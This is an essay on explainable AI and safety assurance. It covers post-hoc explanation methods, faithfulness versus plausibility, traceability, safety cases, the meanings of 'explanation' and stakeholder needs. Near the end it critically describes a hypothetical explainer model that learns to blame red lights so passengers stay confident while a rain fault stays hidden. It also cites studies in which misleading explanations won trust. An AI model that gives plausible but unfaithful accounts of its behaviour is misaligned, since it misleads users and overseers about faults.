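# What "explanation" means in explainable AI, and whether post-hoc explanations support safety assurance

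## Opaque models, explanation methods and safety cases

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most of it concerns machine learning, in which a computer learns from example data how to get from input to output, instead of following steps that a programmer wrote. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists medical treatment, prison sentences and highly automated cars among the areas where such systems now affect people's lives and liberty. People who build, use, regulate or investigate these systems often want to know why a system produced a certain output. Some also hope the answer will help show that the system is safe.

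### Why visible numbers do not make a model understandable

A model, in this sense, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. The neural network, the kind behind most recent AI, consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers known as weights, adds up the products and one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$\text{output} = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

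If the input is a camera image, the $x$'s in the first layer are pixel values, and the last layer might give the probability that the image contains a pedestrian. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a large set of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers can then freeze the trained model's weights before the system goes into use, as Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) assume for aircraft in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*.

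Anyone can inspect all the numbers in some very large models. In October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of a model with one trillion parameters (weights and biases together), as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Reading them at one per second would take more than 31,000 years and would explain little, because a single weight usually means nothing on its own and the network's behavior depends on how very many of them act together. Héder, a researcher at the Hungarian institute SZTAKI, objects to the phrase "black box" because people can see every bit of the model but don't understand it, and he prefers the term "epistemic opacity". An opaque model is a trained model whose route from input to output people cannot follow by inspecting it.

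Models are opaque only partly because of their size. McDermid and colleagues point out that a model may rely on features no human would use, and would then be hard to interpret even if someone could take in its whole structure. Some image classifiers, for example, change their answer when a researcher adds noise too faint for a person to see.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One response is to replace the opaque model with an interpretable one, which is simple or structured enough that people can follow its actual computation, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. The model then serves as its own explanation. However, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that even these types of model become hard to interpret when they take in more inputs than a person can grasp.

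Developers who keep the opaque model can add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model or its output that a separate procedure produces after training. Because the procedure is separate, its account can be wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the way the model works, and plausibility is how well it convinces its reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a picture that highlights a pedestrian's head and legs will look right to most people, even if the network responded to something else.

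Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as why the detector reported a pedestrian in this frame. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, such as what makes it report pedestrians in general. Héder notes that a local explanation may also hold for similar inputs, where "similar" means close together in a mathematical space. The size of that neighbourhood matters a good deal when drawing conclusions about inputs that nobody has explained.

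The main families of post-hoc method differ in what they hand to the reader:

- Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its share in an output. For images the scores usually appear as a heat map, or "saliency map". Methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients get their scores by altering the input or by calculating how sensitive the output is to it.
- A simple stand-in model, or surrogate, imitates the opaque one, either near a single input (as in the method LIME) or across the board.
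- A counterfactual is a changed input that would have led to a different output: the same scene, but with the figure upright instead of crouching.
- Explanation by example picks out particular cases, such as the training images that most influenced an output.
- Concept-based methods look for a human idea, "wheel" or "stripes" for instance, in the network's internal numbers.

### What safety engineers mean by assurance

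Most of safety engineering's vocabulary predates the current wave of machine learning. *System Safety*, by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, takes two definitions from a US military standard. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. When the risk from a hazard is too high, engineers write a safety requirement, a condition the system must meet to make the mishap less likely or less severe.

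Verification confirms with objective evidence that the system meets its stated requirements. Validation confirms that those requirements suit the intended use. Jia and colleagues describe verification as building the system right and validation as building the right system. Safety assurance is all the work of establishing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Certification is a formal finding by an authority or independent body that a product meets stated requirements.

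SMIRK, a demonstrator emergency-braking system described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), illustrates the terms. It runs only in a driving simulator. A radar detects objects on a collision course, and a neural network uses the camera image to classify each object as a person or not. The team identified two hazards. In a "missed pedestrian", the system fails to brake for a person. This could well kill someone, though the driver can still brake. In "ghost braking", the system brakes when it should not, perhaps for a traffic cone, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

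The team used these hazards to derive numerical requirements for every object that the radar places less than four seconds from impact. The network must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres, and keep false positives per image to 0.1% or less. Because the camera supplies ten images a second, a pedestrian missed in one image can still be detected in the next. A further requirement therefore states that in 99% of five-image runs, the network must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. Tests on images not used in training can verify whether the network meets these requirements, but whether 7% was the right limit is a question for validation.

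### How learning breaks the trace from requirement to code

Safety work on conventional software relies on a table of links. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in the agency's software engineering handbook, requires project managers to maintain two-way links between hazards, requirements, design, code and tests. A reviewer can follow the links forwards to find requirements that no code fulfils or no test checks, and backwards to find "orphan" code with no parent requirement. The team must then decide whether the product needs the orphan code. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes similar links under DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, from each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results. These links let the certification authority see that the code meets the requirements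 and contains nothing extra.

A reviewer who tries to trace SMIRK's requirement to identify pedestrians to the neural network's code will find mostly multiplication and addition. Much the same code could detect debris on a runway if it had different weights, because the weights determine the network's behaviour. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map these automatically tuned weights to specific functions, and they call this the traceability issue.

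Test coverage is also a problem. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, because code that no test reaches may hide an unintended function. This measure is nearly worthless for a neural network. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an earlier finding that one randomly chosen input achieved 100% coverage.

Unintended functions are a concern here because they can arise without anyone writing them. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) warns that training can introduce unexpected behaviour which the usual activities neither measure nor prevent. One form is reliance on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no sound connection to it. If nearly every pedestrian in the training images stood on a zebra crossing, the network might learn to respond to white stripes. That behaviour would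 be the equivalent of orphan code, but inspecting the code would not reveal it.

The trouble begins before training because, as Jia and colleagues observe, machine learning often has no clear, predefined specification to check against. For example, no one can write down what every pedestrian might look like. This is a large part of why developers use machine learning. They train a model, measure its errors and refine it until they are satisfied with the results.

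*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) still finds no low-level design that leads from the requirements to the weights. This gap is separate from randomness. Even if a frozen network gave exactly the same output for the same image every time, a reviewer would have no requirement to trace that output to.

The missing trace may not prevent certification of some aviation software. DO-178C sorts programs into levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a frozen network can meet every objective for Level D. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, and the standard has no objectives for those at Level D. The missing trace is therefore a problem at the higher levels, where failures are more serious.

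### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Developers who cannot trace how a model works can still make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says the idea emerged in industries such as energy and transport, where assurance had meant following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to assess the safety of the whole system.

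Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, and a reviewer should presume the system is unsafe until convinced by the argument. Critics reply that a good safety case is very hard to write or review, and that a poor one creates false assurance. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

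Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out a method for building safety cases for machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which includes standard argument patterns. SMIRK's developers followed it and produced 34 documents, data sets and other items. A case of this kind, shortened to three lines, might read as follows. The italics mark where someone might want to insert an explanation.

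- Claim: on the simulated country roads within its scope, the detector is safe enough to control emergency braking.
- Argument: the numerical limits keep the risk from missed pedestrians and ghost braking acceptable, the detector meets those limits, and the tests represent the conditions of use. *The detector also responds to people and not to their surroundings, so its good results should carry over to scenes that nobody tested.*
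- Evidence: the hazard analysis, inspections of the requirements and data specifications, results on images kept out of training, and braking trials in the simulator. *Heat maps highlight the pedestrian in a sample of images.*

Explanations are attractive in a safety case because tests cover only some scenes, and a reviewer would like some reason to expect the same performance elsewhere. SMIRK's safety case does not use explanations, and Borg and colleagues state that their models do not explain their outputs. Jia and colleagues, who studied a system that advises on taking hospital patients off mechanical ventilation, do give explanations a role in the safety case, for example to show that predictions rest on valid clinical factors. They add that explanation methods alone are not sufficient to assure safety.

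### From printed rules to learned models

In the 1970s, long before deep neural networks were in common use, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that could explain its reasoning about infectious disease. It was an expert system, which applies if-then rules obtained from specialists. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's own retrospective, Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule to help with debugging, and it later grew into the commands WHY and HOW. If a doctor typed WHY when MYCIN asked whether an infection began in hospital, the program printed an English version of Rule 037, which linked the answer to a family of bacteria. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, thought that where the rules were clear enough, explaining could "simply entail printing each rule". The program had used the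 rule it printed, so there was little doubt that the explanation was faithful, but it left out the medical reasons for the rule. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) recounts how researchers came to regard restating rules in this way as inadequate. Learned models, which came later, had no such rules to print. In May 2017 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched a four-year XAI programme to help users understand, appropriately trust and manage such systems. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its three strategies: altering neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, building interpretable models, and experimenting on an opaque model from outside to infer an approximate, explainable copy.

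MYCIN's makers planned for several types of question, which the program could answer from its stored knowledge and its record of the consultation. An opaque model has no stored rules to print, but people still ask different things of it. This raises the question of what developers, users, regulators and courts each mean when they ask for an explanation, and whether any single discipline can supply it. It also raises the question of whether an explanation that a separate procedure produces after training can serve as evidence that a system is safe enough to certify.

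## What the word "explanation" can mean

Researchers often call a model interpretable or explainable without saying what they mean. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, considered two possible reasons: everyone agrees on the definition but nobody has written it down, or the term is ill-defined. Lipton's reading of the literature suggested the second. Later authors have offered many definitions, but these conflict. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, tabulated sixteen papers and found that some treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms while others distinguish sharply between them. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, call "explanation" a suitcase word, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings.

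People use "explanation" to mean at least five things: an account of the mechanism that caused an output, a simplified description of how a model behaves, a justification for an output, an answer to "why this rather than that?", and an act of communication that succeeds when the listener understands.

An example from Gilpin and colleagues helps to distinguish these meanings. A neural network classifies medical scans, and a heat map of one "cancer" result highlights the hospital's name printed on the image. Suppose a specialist cancer centre supplied most of the cancer cases in the training data, so the network learned to respond to the centre's name. Gilpin and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and give no measurements for it.

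### Mechanisms and simplified descriptions

The most literal explanation of a model's result is the computation that produced it. Lipton describes three ways a person might follow a model's workings. The person might be able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Each input, weight and calculation might have an intuitive meaning. Or the person might understand the training algorithm well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution. Large neural networks do badly on all three, and Lipton remarks that humans do too.

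A usable account of the mechanism has to pick out causes. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, recommends a definition by the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl. Put informally, a set of facts is an actual cause of an event if three conditions hold: the facts and the event both occurred, the event would not have occurred if those facts had been different in some way, and the set contains nothing irrelevant. Let $h$ be 1 if the centre's name is on the scan and 0 if someone has painted over it, and let $r$ be the rest of the image. The name caused the network $f$ to report cancer if

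$$f(1, r) = \text{cancer} \quad \text{and} \quad f(0, r) = \text{no cancer}$$

Most XAI methods provide explanations in a looser sense. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) compare the output of these methods to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which engineers use every day although it is inaccurate at very large and very small scales. To use such a model without being misled, people need to know where it stops working. Its maker has to trade off simplicity, accuracy and the range of cases it covers.

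Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a person identifying insects. If this person learns a supposed bee has three wings instead of four, they assume it has lost one. If they learn it has two, they may decide it is a fly. Many methods give each feature a single importance score, but one score for "number of wings" cannot describe both reactions.

A simplified description of the cancer classifier could match its outputs and still get their cause wrong. If nearly every scan with the centre's name on it also shows a large shadow, then "large shadow means cancer" will predict the network's answers about as well as "centre's name means cancer". Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, compare this to drawing curves through a single data point. Infinitely many curves fit the point, and infinitely many explanations fit a decision, but only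 one matches the process behind it. Telling the two rules apart requires scans that have one feature without the other, such as a scan from a different hospital that shows a large shadow, and the test set may have few of those.

### Reasons that justify an output

Miller adopts a definition in which a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. A patient whose doctor recommends surgery, for example, will want a justification. McDermid and colleagues argue that XAI methods do not supply explanations of this kind. The methods describe the model and can partly explain what caused an output. But a feature gets a large weight because it helped the model produce accurate results in training, and whether that weight is justified is a question for the people who chose the data and trained the model. In the hospital case, someone would have to ask them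 why they left the names on the scans.

An explanation of a model's output can describe how the model produced it or give a reason to accept it. Suppose a network reports cancer because the scan came from a cancer centre. That explanation describes the network accurately but is a bad reason to operate. Gilpin and colleagues say that it is true to the model, but the model is faulty. Now suppose a separate program writes, "The scan shows an irregular mass in the left lung." A surgeon might accept this as a reason, and the patient might really have such a mass, but it is a false account of what the network did. People give explanations of this sort too. Lipton cites journalists and social scientists who found that college admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

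A faithful explanation can reflect a real pattern in the world and still be a bad reason for a decision. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given them less of the treatment that had lowered their risk.

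### Why this rather than that

Miller's survey found that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had expected. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. For example, "Because she was hot" answers the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that as well.

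A contrastive answer only has to cite what differs between fact and foil, so it can be much shorter than a full list of causes. An answer to why a program labelled an animal a beetle and not a spider only has to say that the animal has six legs. The program may also have used the animal's eyes and wings, but the answer doesn't need to mention them.

For the cancer classifier, the choice of foil can determine whether an explanation reveals the shortcut. Suppose the network responds to both the centre's name and shadows. If a doctor asks why it reported cancer for this scan and not for another from the same centre, the correct answer is the shadow, since both scans carry the name. If the doctor instead chooses a scan with a similar shadow from a general hospital, the correct answer is the name. Both answers are faithful, but a reviewer who only compared scans from the same centre would get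 true, reassuring answers that never mentioned the name.

People also tend to leave the foil unstated, so software has to ask for it or guess it. If the software instead treated every "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?", it would have to list all the causes of P, according to an argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton (a different Lipton from the one above) that Miller reports.

### Explanation as communication

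Miller separates the mental work of finding an explanation, the explanation itself, and the social process of passing it to someone else. On this view, a program that extracts and displays the causes of an output has not necessarily explained anything. Miller calls extracting and displaying causes "causal attribution" and thinks much of XAI does only this. A developer who sees a heat map highlight the hospital's name will grasp the problem at once, but a patient might see a red patch over some lettering and need someone to say what it means.

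Communication succeeds when the listener understands, but the explainer may only be able to see whether the listener is satisfied. The explainer and listener may also have different goals. Miller points out that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a convincing but less likely explanation might work better than the true cause.

### The photocopier experiment

The best-known evidence that people accept empty explanations is a study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, of 120 adults using a library copying machine at the City University of New York. Just before each person put money in, an experimenter with either 5 or 20 pages to copy asked to go first. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and large if the experimenter had more. Some people heard no reason, some heard "because I'm in a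 rush", and some heard "because I have to make copies", which added no information to the request. The table shows how many let the experimenter go first.

| Reason | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty ("I have to make copies") | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real ("I'm in a rush") | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people agree out of habit to a request that comes with a reason, but that they pay attention to what the reason is when agreeing takes some effort.

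But the groups were small. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), estimates that the empty reason raised compliance with small favours by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. This effect was also 33 points larger than the effect for large favours, with a standard error of 19, so the experiment is weak evidence that empty reasons stop working when more is at stake. Folkes, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), ran similar experiments at copying machines and did not get the original result. People complied less with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reasons. Folkes used different wording, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

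The experiment supports the claim that people's acceptance of an explanation is a poor guide to what it contains. Researchers can therefore study an explanation's readers to find out whether it is plausible, but they have to study the model to find out whether it is faithful. Gilpin and colleagues cite the experiment as proof of a stronger claim, that people are satisfied with anything that has the form of an explanation. It doesn't prove this even for small favours, because Langer and colleagues counted who stepped aside and did not measure who was satisfied or who understood. The empty reason was also presumably true, since the experimenter would have had copies to make.

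Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) later tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people, in three groups of ten, to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, using a mock-up of a diet app that recommended salad for lunch. Four people chose salad in the group that saw real explanations, four in the group that saw empty ones such as "Please enter your age, weight and height because the algorithm takes them into account," and none in the group that saw no explanations. Both kinds of explanation received similar trust ratings. With such small groups, these results are only suggestive.

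Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger experiment that also measured what people had learned. They split 189 people into three equal groups. Everyone practised choosing the best age at which to claim US Social Security payments, then took a test without help. During practice, one group received informative explanations, another received empty ones and the third received none. People rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying, but those who read the informative ones made significantly smaller errors on the test than those who read the empty ones. They also did significantly better than the group with no explanations when measured by bonus payments for accuracy, but not when measured by average error.

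Other results show that plausible explanations do not always persuade people. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), neither faithful nor random explanations raised people's reported trust, and adding explanations to the most accurate classifier lowered it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. Such suspicion would be appropriate in the hospital case, but it could also lead people to distrust a sound model that uses unfamiliar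 features.

### Explainable to whom, and in what respect

Software engineers have tried to handle the different meanings by making "explainable" a relation. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, trace the idea to Köhl and colleagues, who proposed in 2019 that a requirement for explainability should name the target group, the context, and the aspect that needs explaining. Chazette and colleagues objected that this still left open what exactly someone had to explain. In their version, a system $S$ is explainable in some aspect $X$, to an addressee $A$, in a context $C$, under the following condition:

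$$\text{Explainable}(S, X, A, C) \iff \text{some explainer can give } A \text{ information that enables } A \text{ to understand } X \text{ in } C$$

The definition rules out saying only that the cancer classifier "is explainable". A heat map may make it explainable to a developer in one aspect, namely which part of the scan affected the result. But the map does not explain other aspects to that developer, such as how the classifier would perform at a hospital whose name was not in its training data. The patient, a different addressee, might need a conversation to understand even the first aspect.

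Much of the definition depends on what "understand" means. If understanding requires grasping something true, the invented mass in the left lung explains nothing about the network, even if it satisfies the surgeon. If an evaluator assumes that a satisfied reader understands, empty and false explanations again meet the definition. The definition also requires only that an explainer could succeed, so a system might count as explainable because a specialist could account for its outputs after a month's work, even if nobody has done so.

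For 18 months, Sporsem and colleagues followed a hospital project in Norway whose model estimated an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The project team tried XAI methods but could not get explanations that satisfied the clinicians. A simple graph of the model's prediction worked better, because the clinicians could check it against their own assessment of the child. This supports the demand to name the addressee and the aspect, since these clinicians did not need an account of the network's inner workings. The trial was small, with three clinicians and nine infants, and it studied what made clinicians trust the system. Such checks can miss shortcuts. If most of the centre's patients did have cancer, a radiologist's own readings would match the cancer classifier's results most of the time.

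### One account or many

Gilpin and colleagues think "explanation" will continue to have several meanings. They imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it hit the wall to save a life, and a court wants to know which rules led to the damage and who is responsible. They argue that an explanation made for one of these audiences is useless to the others, so they reject any single measure of a good explanation. Instead, they propose something like a nutrition label, with separate ratings for qualities such as faithfulness and level of detail.

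Some philosophers would say that all three people want the same kind of thing. David Lewis held that to explain an event is "to provide some information about its causal history". On this view, the developer, the passenger and the court are asking about different parts of one history. Most writers on contrast in Miller's survey also hold that every why-question has a foil, whether or not anyone states it. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) combines these ideas by extending a general causal model of explanation to questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?", and applies the extended model to classification and planning.

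There are several objections to a single account:

- Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every question has a foil. People who are merely curious may ask why an object has some property, and want an unbroken chain of causes instead of a difference.
- Daniel Dennett points out that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, whereas ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to roll.
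- Some explanations do not seem to be about causes at all, such as an explanation of what someone meant by a remark.
- Earlier single accounts did not last. Hempel and Oppenheim treated explanation as logical deduction and Kelley treated it as statistics, and Miller reports that most researchers no longer accept either as a theory of everyday explanation.

Lewis's view can accommodate some of this. A designer's purpose is part of the causal history of a ball bearing, and an unbroken chain of causes is a larger piece of that history than a contrast picks out. The view has more trouble with justification. Whether a cancer diagnosis gives a surgeon good reason to operate depends on medical evidence and on what the patient stands to gain or lose, and a complete causal history of the network's output would not settle it. To that extent the pluralists are right, because asking why the network reported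 cancer is different from asking whether its report is a good reason to operate.

The two sides differ most in practice over whether an explanation may be false. Gilpin and colleagues warn against systems that people trust without good grounds, yet their table of requirements lists "low" faithfulness as suitable when the aim is to give affected people confidence. Sheh and Monteath similarly accept that a service robot might give its user a believable story rather than a true one, though they insist on the real decision process for accident investigation and legal compliance. If explaining means giving information about causes, a story that is false of the network does not explain its output to anyone, and calling it an explanation for laypeople hides this. Differences between audiences are a good reason to vary the detail, vocabulary and foil, but not to relax faithfulness, particularly for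 patients, who are less able than developers to notice that an account is wrong.

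## What developers, users, affected people and investigators each need

Gilpin and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian, but they give few details. Some invented details make it easier to work out what each person would need to hear. Suppose the car was travelling at 50 km/h and needed about 14 metres to stop. Someone stepped out from behind a parked van about 20 metres ahead, so the car could have stopped in its lane if it had recognised them immediately. Its camera took ten images a second, and its pedestrian-detection network missed the person in the first six images that showed them. It recognised them in the seventh, when the car was 12 metres away and could no longer stop in time, so the car swerved into the wall.

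### Four explanations of one crash

People who ask why the car hit the wall might need explanations like these:

- A developer wants to know what to change. "The van hid the person's legs in six images, and the network's score for 'pedestrian' stayed below the detection threshold. If we paint out the van, the score rises above it."
- The passenger wants to know what the car was doing. "The car detected someone in the road 12 metres ahead, which was too close to stop, so it steered into the wall instead of hitting them."
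- An accident investigator wants to prevent the next crash. "The car recognised the person 0.6 seconds after they came into view. The delay recurs when we replay the recording, and without it the car stops in time. Other cars with this software have the same fault."
- A court wants to know who is responsible. "The car followed the manufacturer's rule to accept damage to property if that avoids hitting a person. The manufacturer also chose the detection threshold, and sold the car after testing it on very few partly hidden pedestrians."

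The developer's explanation would mean little to the passenger, and the court couldn't learn from it who chose the threshold. The passenger's explanation is true but omits the six missed images, so a developer who heard only this would find nothing to fix. The investigator's explanation establishes that the fault will recur, but not what in the network causes it or who should pay for the wall. The court's explanation identifies the people who made the important choices, but doesn't contain the information needed to repair the network.

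Gilpin and colleagues go too far in calling such explanations useless to other audiences. The investigator would want the developer's test with the van before recommending a remedy, and the court would want the investigator's timeline. All four explanations draw on the same facts, and none contradicts another. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, raise the possibility of a single layered explanation instead of a different one for each audience. The passenger could then stop at the first layer or go on to the missed images.

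An investigator can only explain the crash if someone has kept the right records. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) say in *Interpretable to Whom?* that forensic work requires a system to store its decisions and explanations, or to be able to regenerate the explanations exactly as they were. An investigator may also want to try changed inputs, and the system must respond to them as it would have on the day of the crash. This can take a lot of resources if the model has kept learning since. Painting out the van and running the images through a newer network would not reveal why the old one missed the person. A stored explanation only records what the passenger heard, which may have been wrong, so it is not enough either.

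### Three ways to classify stakeholders

Gilpin and colleagues' example leaves out the pedestrian, who never chose to use the car and might ask why it came so close before reacting. Several researchers have listed stakeholders more fully. Preece and colleagues divide them into four communities: developers, who build applications; theorists, who study how neural networks work; ethicists, who include policymakers, lawyers, journalists and others concerned with fairness and accountability; and users, who include everyone involved in a process that the system affects.

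Tomsett and colleagues define six roles by a person's relation to the system. Creators build or own it, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions based on those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. One person can have several roles.

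McDermid and colleagues focus on people outside the development team and list eight classes: prediction-recipients (such as patients and mortgage applicants), end users, expert users, regulators, service providers, accident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers. They also list six purposes an explanation might serve: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement.

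The people connected with the crash would fall into these categories roughly as follows.

| Person | Community (Preece) | Role (Tomsett) | Class (McDermid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who trained the network | Developer | Creator | Service provider (the employer) |
| Passenger | User | Operator, decision-subject | End user |
| Pedestrian | User | Decision-subject | Prediction-recipient |
| Person filmed for the training images | Ethicist | Data-subject | None |
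| Accident investigator | Ethicist | Examiner | Accident investigator |
| Judge | Ethicist | Examiner | Courts |

The lists disagree most about the people who check a system. Tomsett and colleagues' examiners include both safety testers, who look at possible future outputs, and investigators, who look at past ones. McDermid and colleagues separate these jobs because they require different explanations. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs global explanations before anyone uses it. An investigator needs both local and global explanations after an incident, to find out what happened and whether it could happen again. This division is more useful for safety assurance because an explanation of one crash gives a regulator little information about the scenes they have to worry about.

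There is also disagreement about which methods suit which people. Preece and colleagues suggest that developers and theorists, who care how a system works, tend to want explanations drawn from inside the network. Users and ethicists care more about what it does, so they often find approximations made from outside useful. Preece and colleagues admit that this risks overgeneralising, and the crash is a counterexample. The investigator counts as an ethicist in their grouping, but has to establish why the network missed the person, and an approximation might get that wrong.

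The roles Tomsett and colleagues define are hard to apply to the crash for a different reason. They hold that every system has an executor. At a bank, this could be the employee who reads a risk score and decides on a loan, but no person decided that the car should swerve. They allow that machines may increasingly fill some of the roles, but if the car was the executor, an investigator would have no person in that role to question.

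*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises classifications by role because they confuse what people know with what they need. An auditor might want the same case-by-case detail as a developer without having a developer's knowledge of machine learning. Needs can also vary within the same job. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of clinicians' views, a senior nurse thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Another nurse wanted less explanation for a recommendation about beds than for a diagnosis of pneumonia.

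None of the three lists came from a systematic study of what people ask for. Tomsett and colleagues developed theirs by discussing scenarios and reading earlier work. McDermid and colleagues relied on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and call for empirical research to test the result. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) did interview industry practitioners, and identified three roles: model builders, model breakers and model consumers. These roles describe people who work with models, so the pedestrian does not clearly fit any of them.

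### Does anyone need an unfaithful explanation?

Gilpin and colleagues also recommend a level of faithfulness for each audience. Their table, slightly shortened, is as follows.

| Audience | Purpose | Detail to include | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Debugging | Process and data | High |
| Users | Interaction | Features of the decision and the domain | Medium |
| Affected stakeholders | Confidence | Goals and risks | Low |
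| Regulators | Responsibility | Decisions by the system and its developers, with audit trails | High |

The table has a separate column for detail, so "low" probably doesn't just mean that a worried patient or passenger needs less of it. Gilpin and colleagues suggest measuring faithfulness by the share of cases in which an explanation describes the model correctly. A method that is 85% faithful would fail to do so in 15% of cases. They give no figure for "low", but by this measure it means that affected people would often get a wrong account of the model.

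The obvious objection is that this would encourage people to trust systems that don't deserve it, and Gilpin and colleagues make much of this argument themselves. They distinguish a trusted system, which people are willing to rely on, from a trustworthy one, which deserves that reliance. They warn that explanations could make a system trusted without making it trustworthy, and compare this to a "dark pattern", a design that tricks people into acting against their own goals. An explanation meant to build confidence, with little regard for how the model works, seems to fit that description.

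*A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen unintentionally. Suppose a second model explains a self-driving car's actions and learns from passengers' reactions. Passengers are happier to hear that the car stopped for a red light than that it stopped because of rain. The second model may therefore learn to blame red lights, even if the car has a fault that makes it stop whenever it rains. The passengers would feel confident and have no reason to report the fault.

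In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) found that misleading explanations led even people with relevant expertise to trust a problematic model. Such explanations would probably mislead patients and passengers too.

Hiding faults may not make people feel safer. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and played them spoken explanations of a self-driving car's actions. Vague explanations concealed the car's perception errors, while specific ones revealed either a few errors or many. The researchers expected passengers to feel safer with the vague explanations, but found no significant overall effect of specificity on perceived safety. Passengers did feel less safe and more anxious when specific explanations revealed many errors rather than a few.

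Some of that anxiety may be unhelpful, because errors such as mistaking a van for a bus often have no consequences. But an explanation can spare passengers this anxiety and still be faithful. For example, "Stopping for a vehicle ahead" is vague but true whether the software classified the vehicle as a van or a bus.

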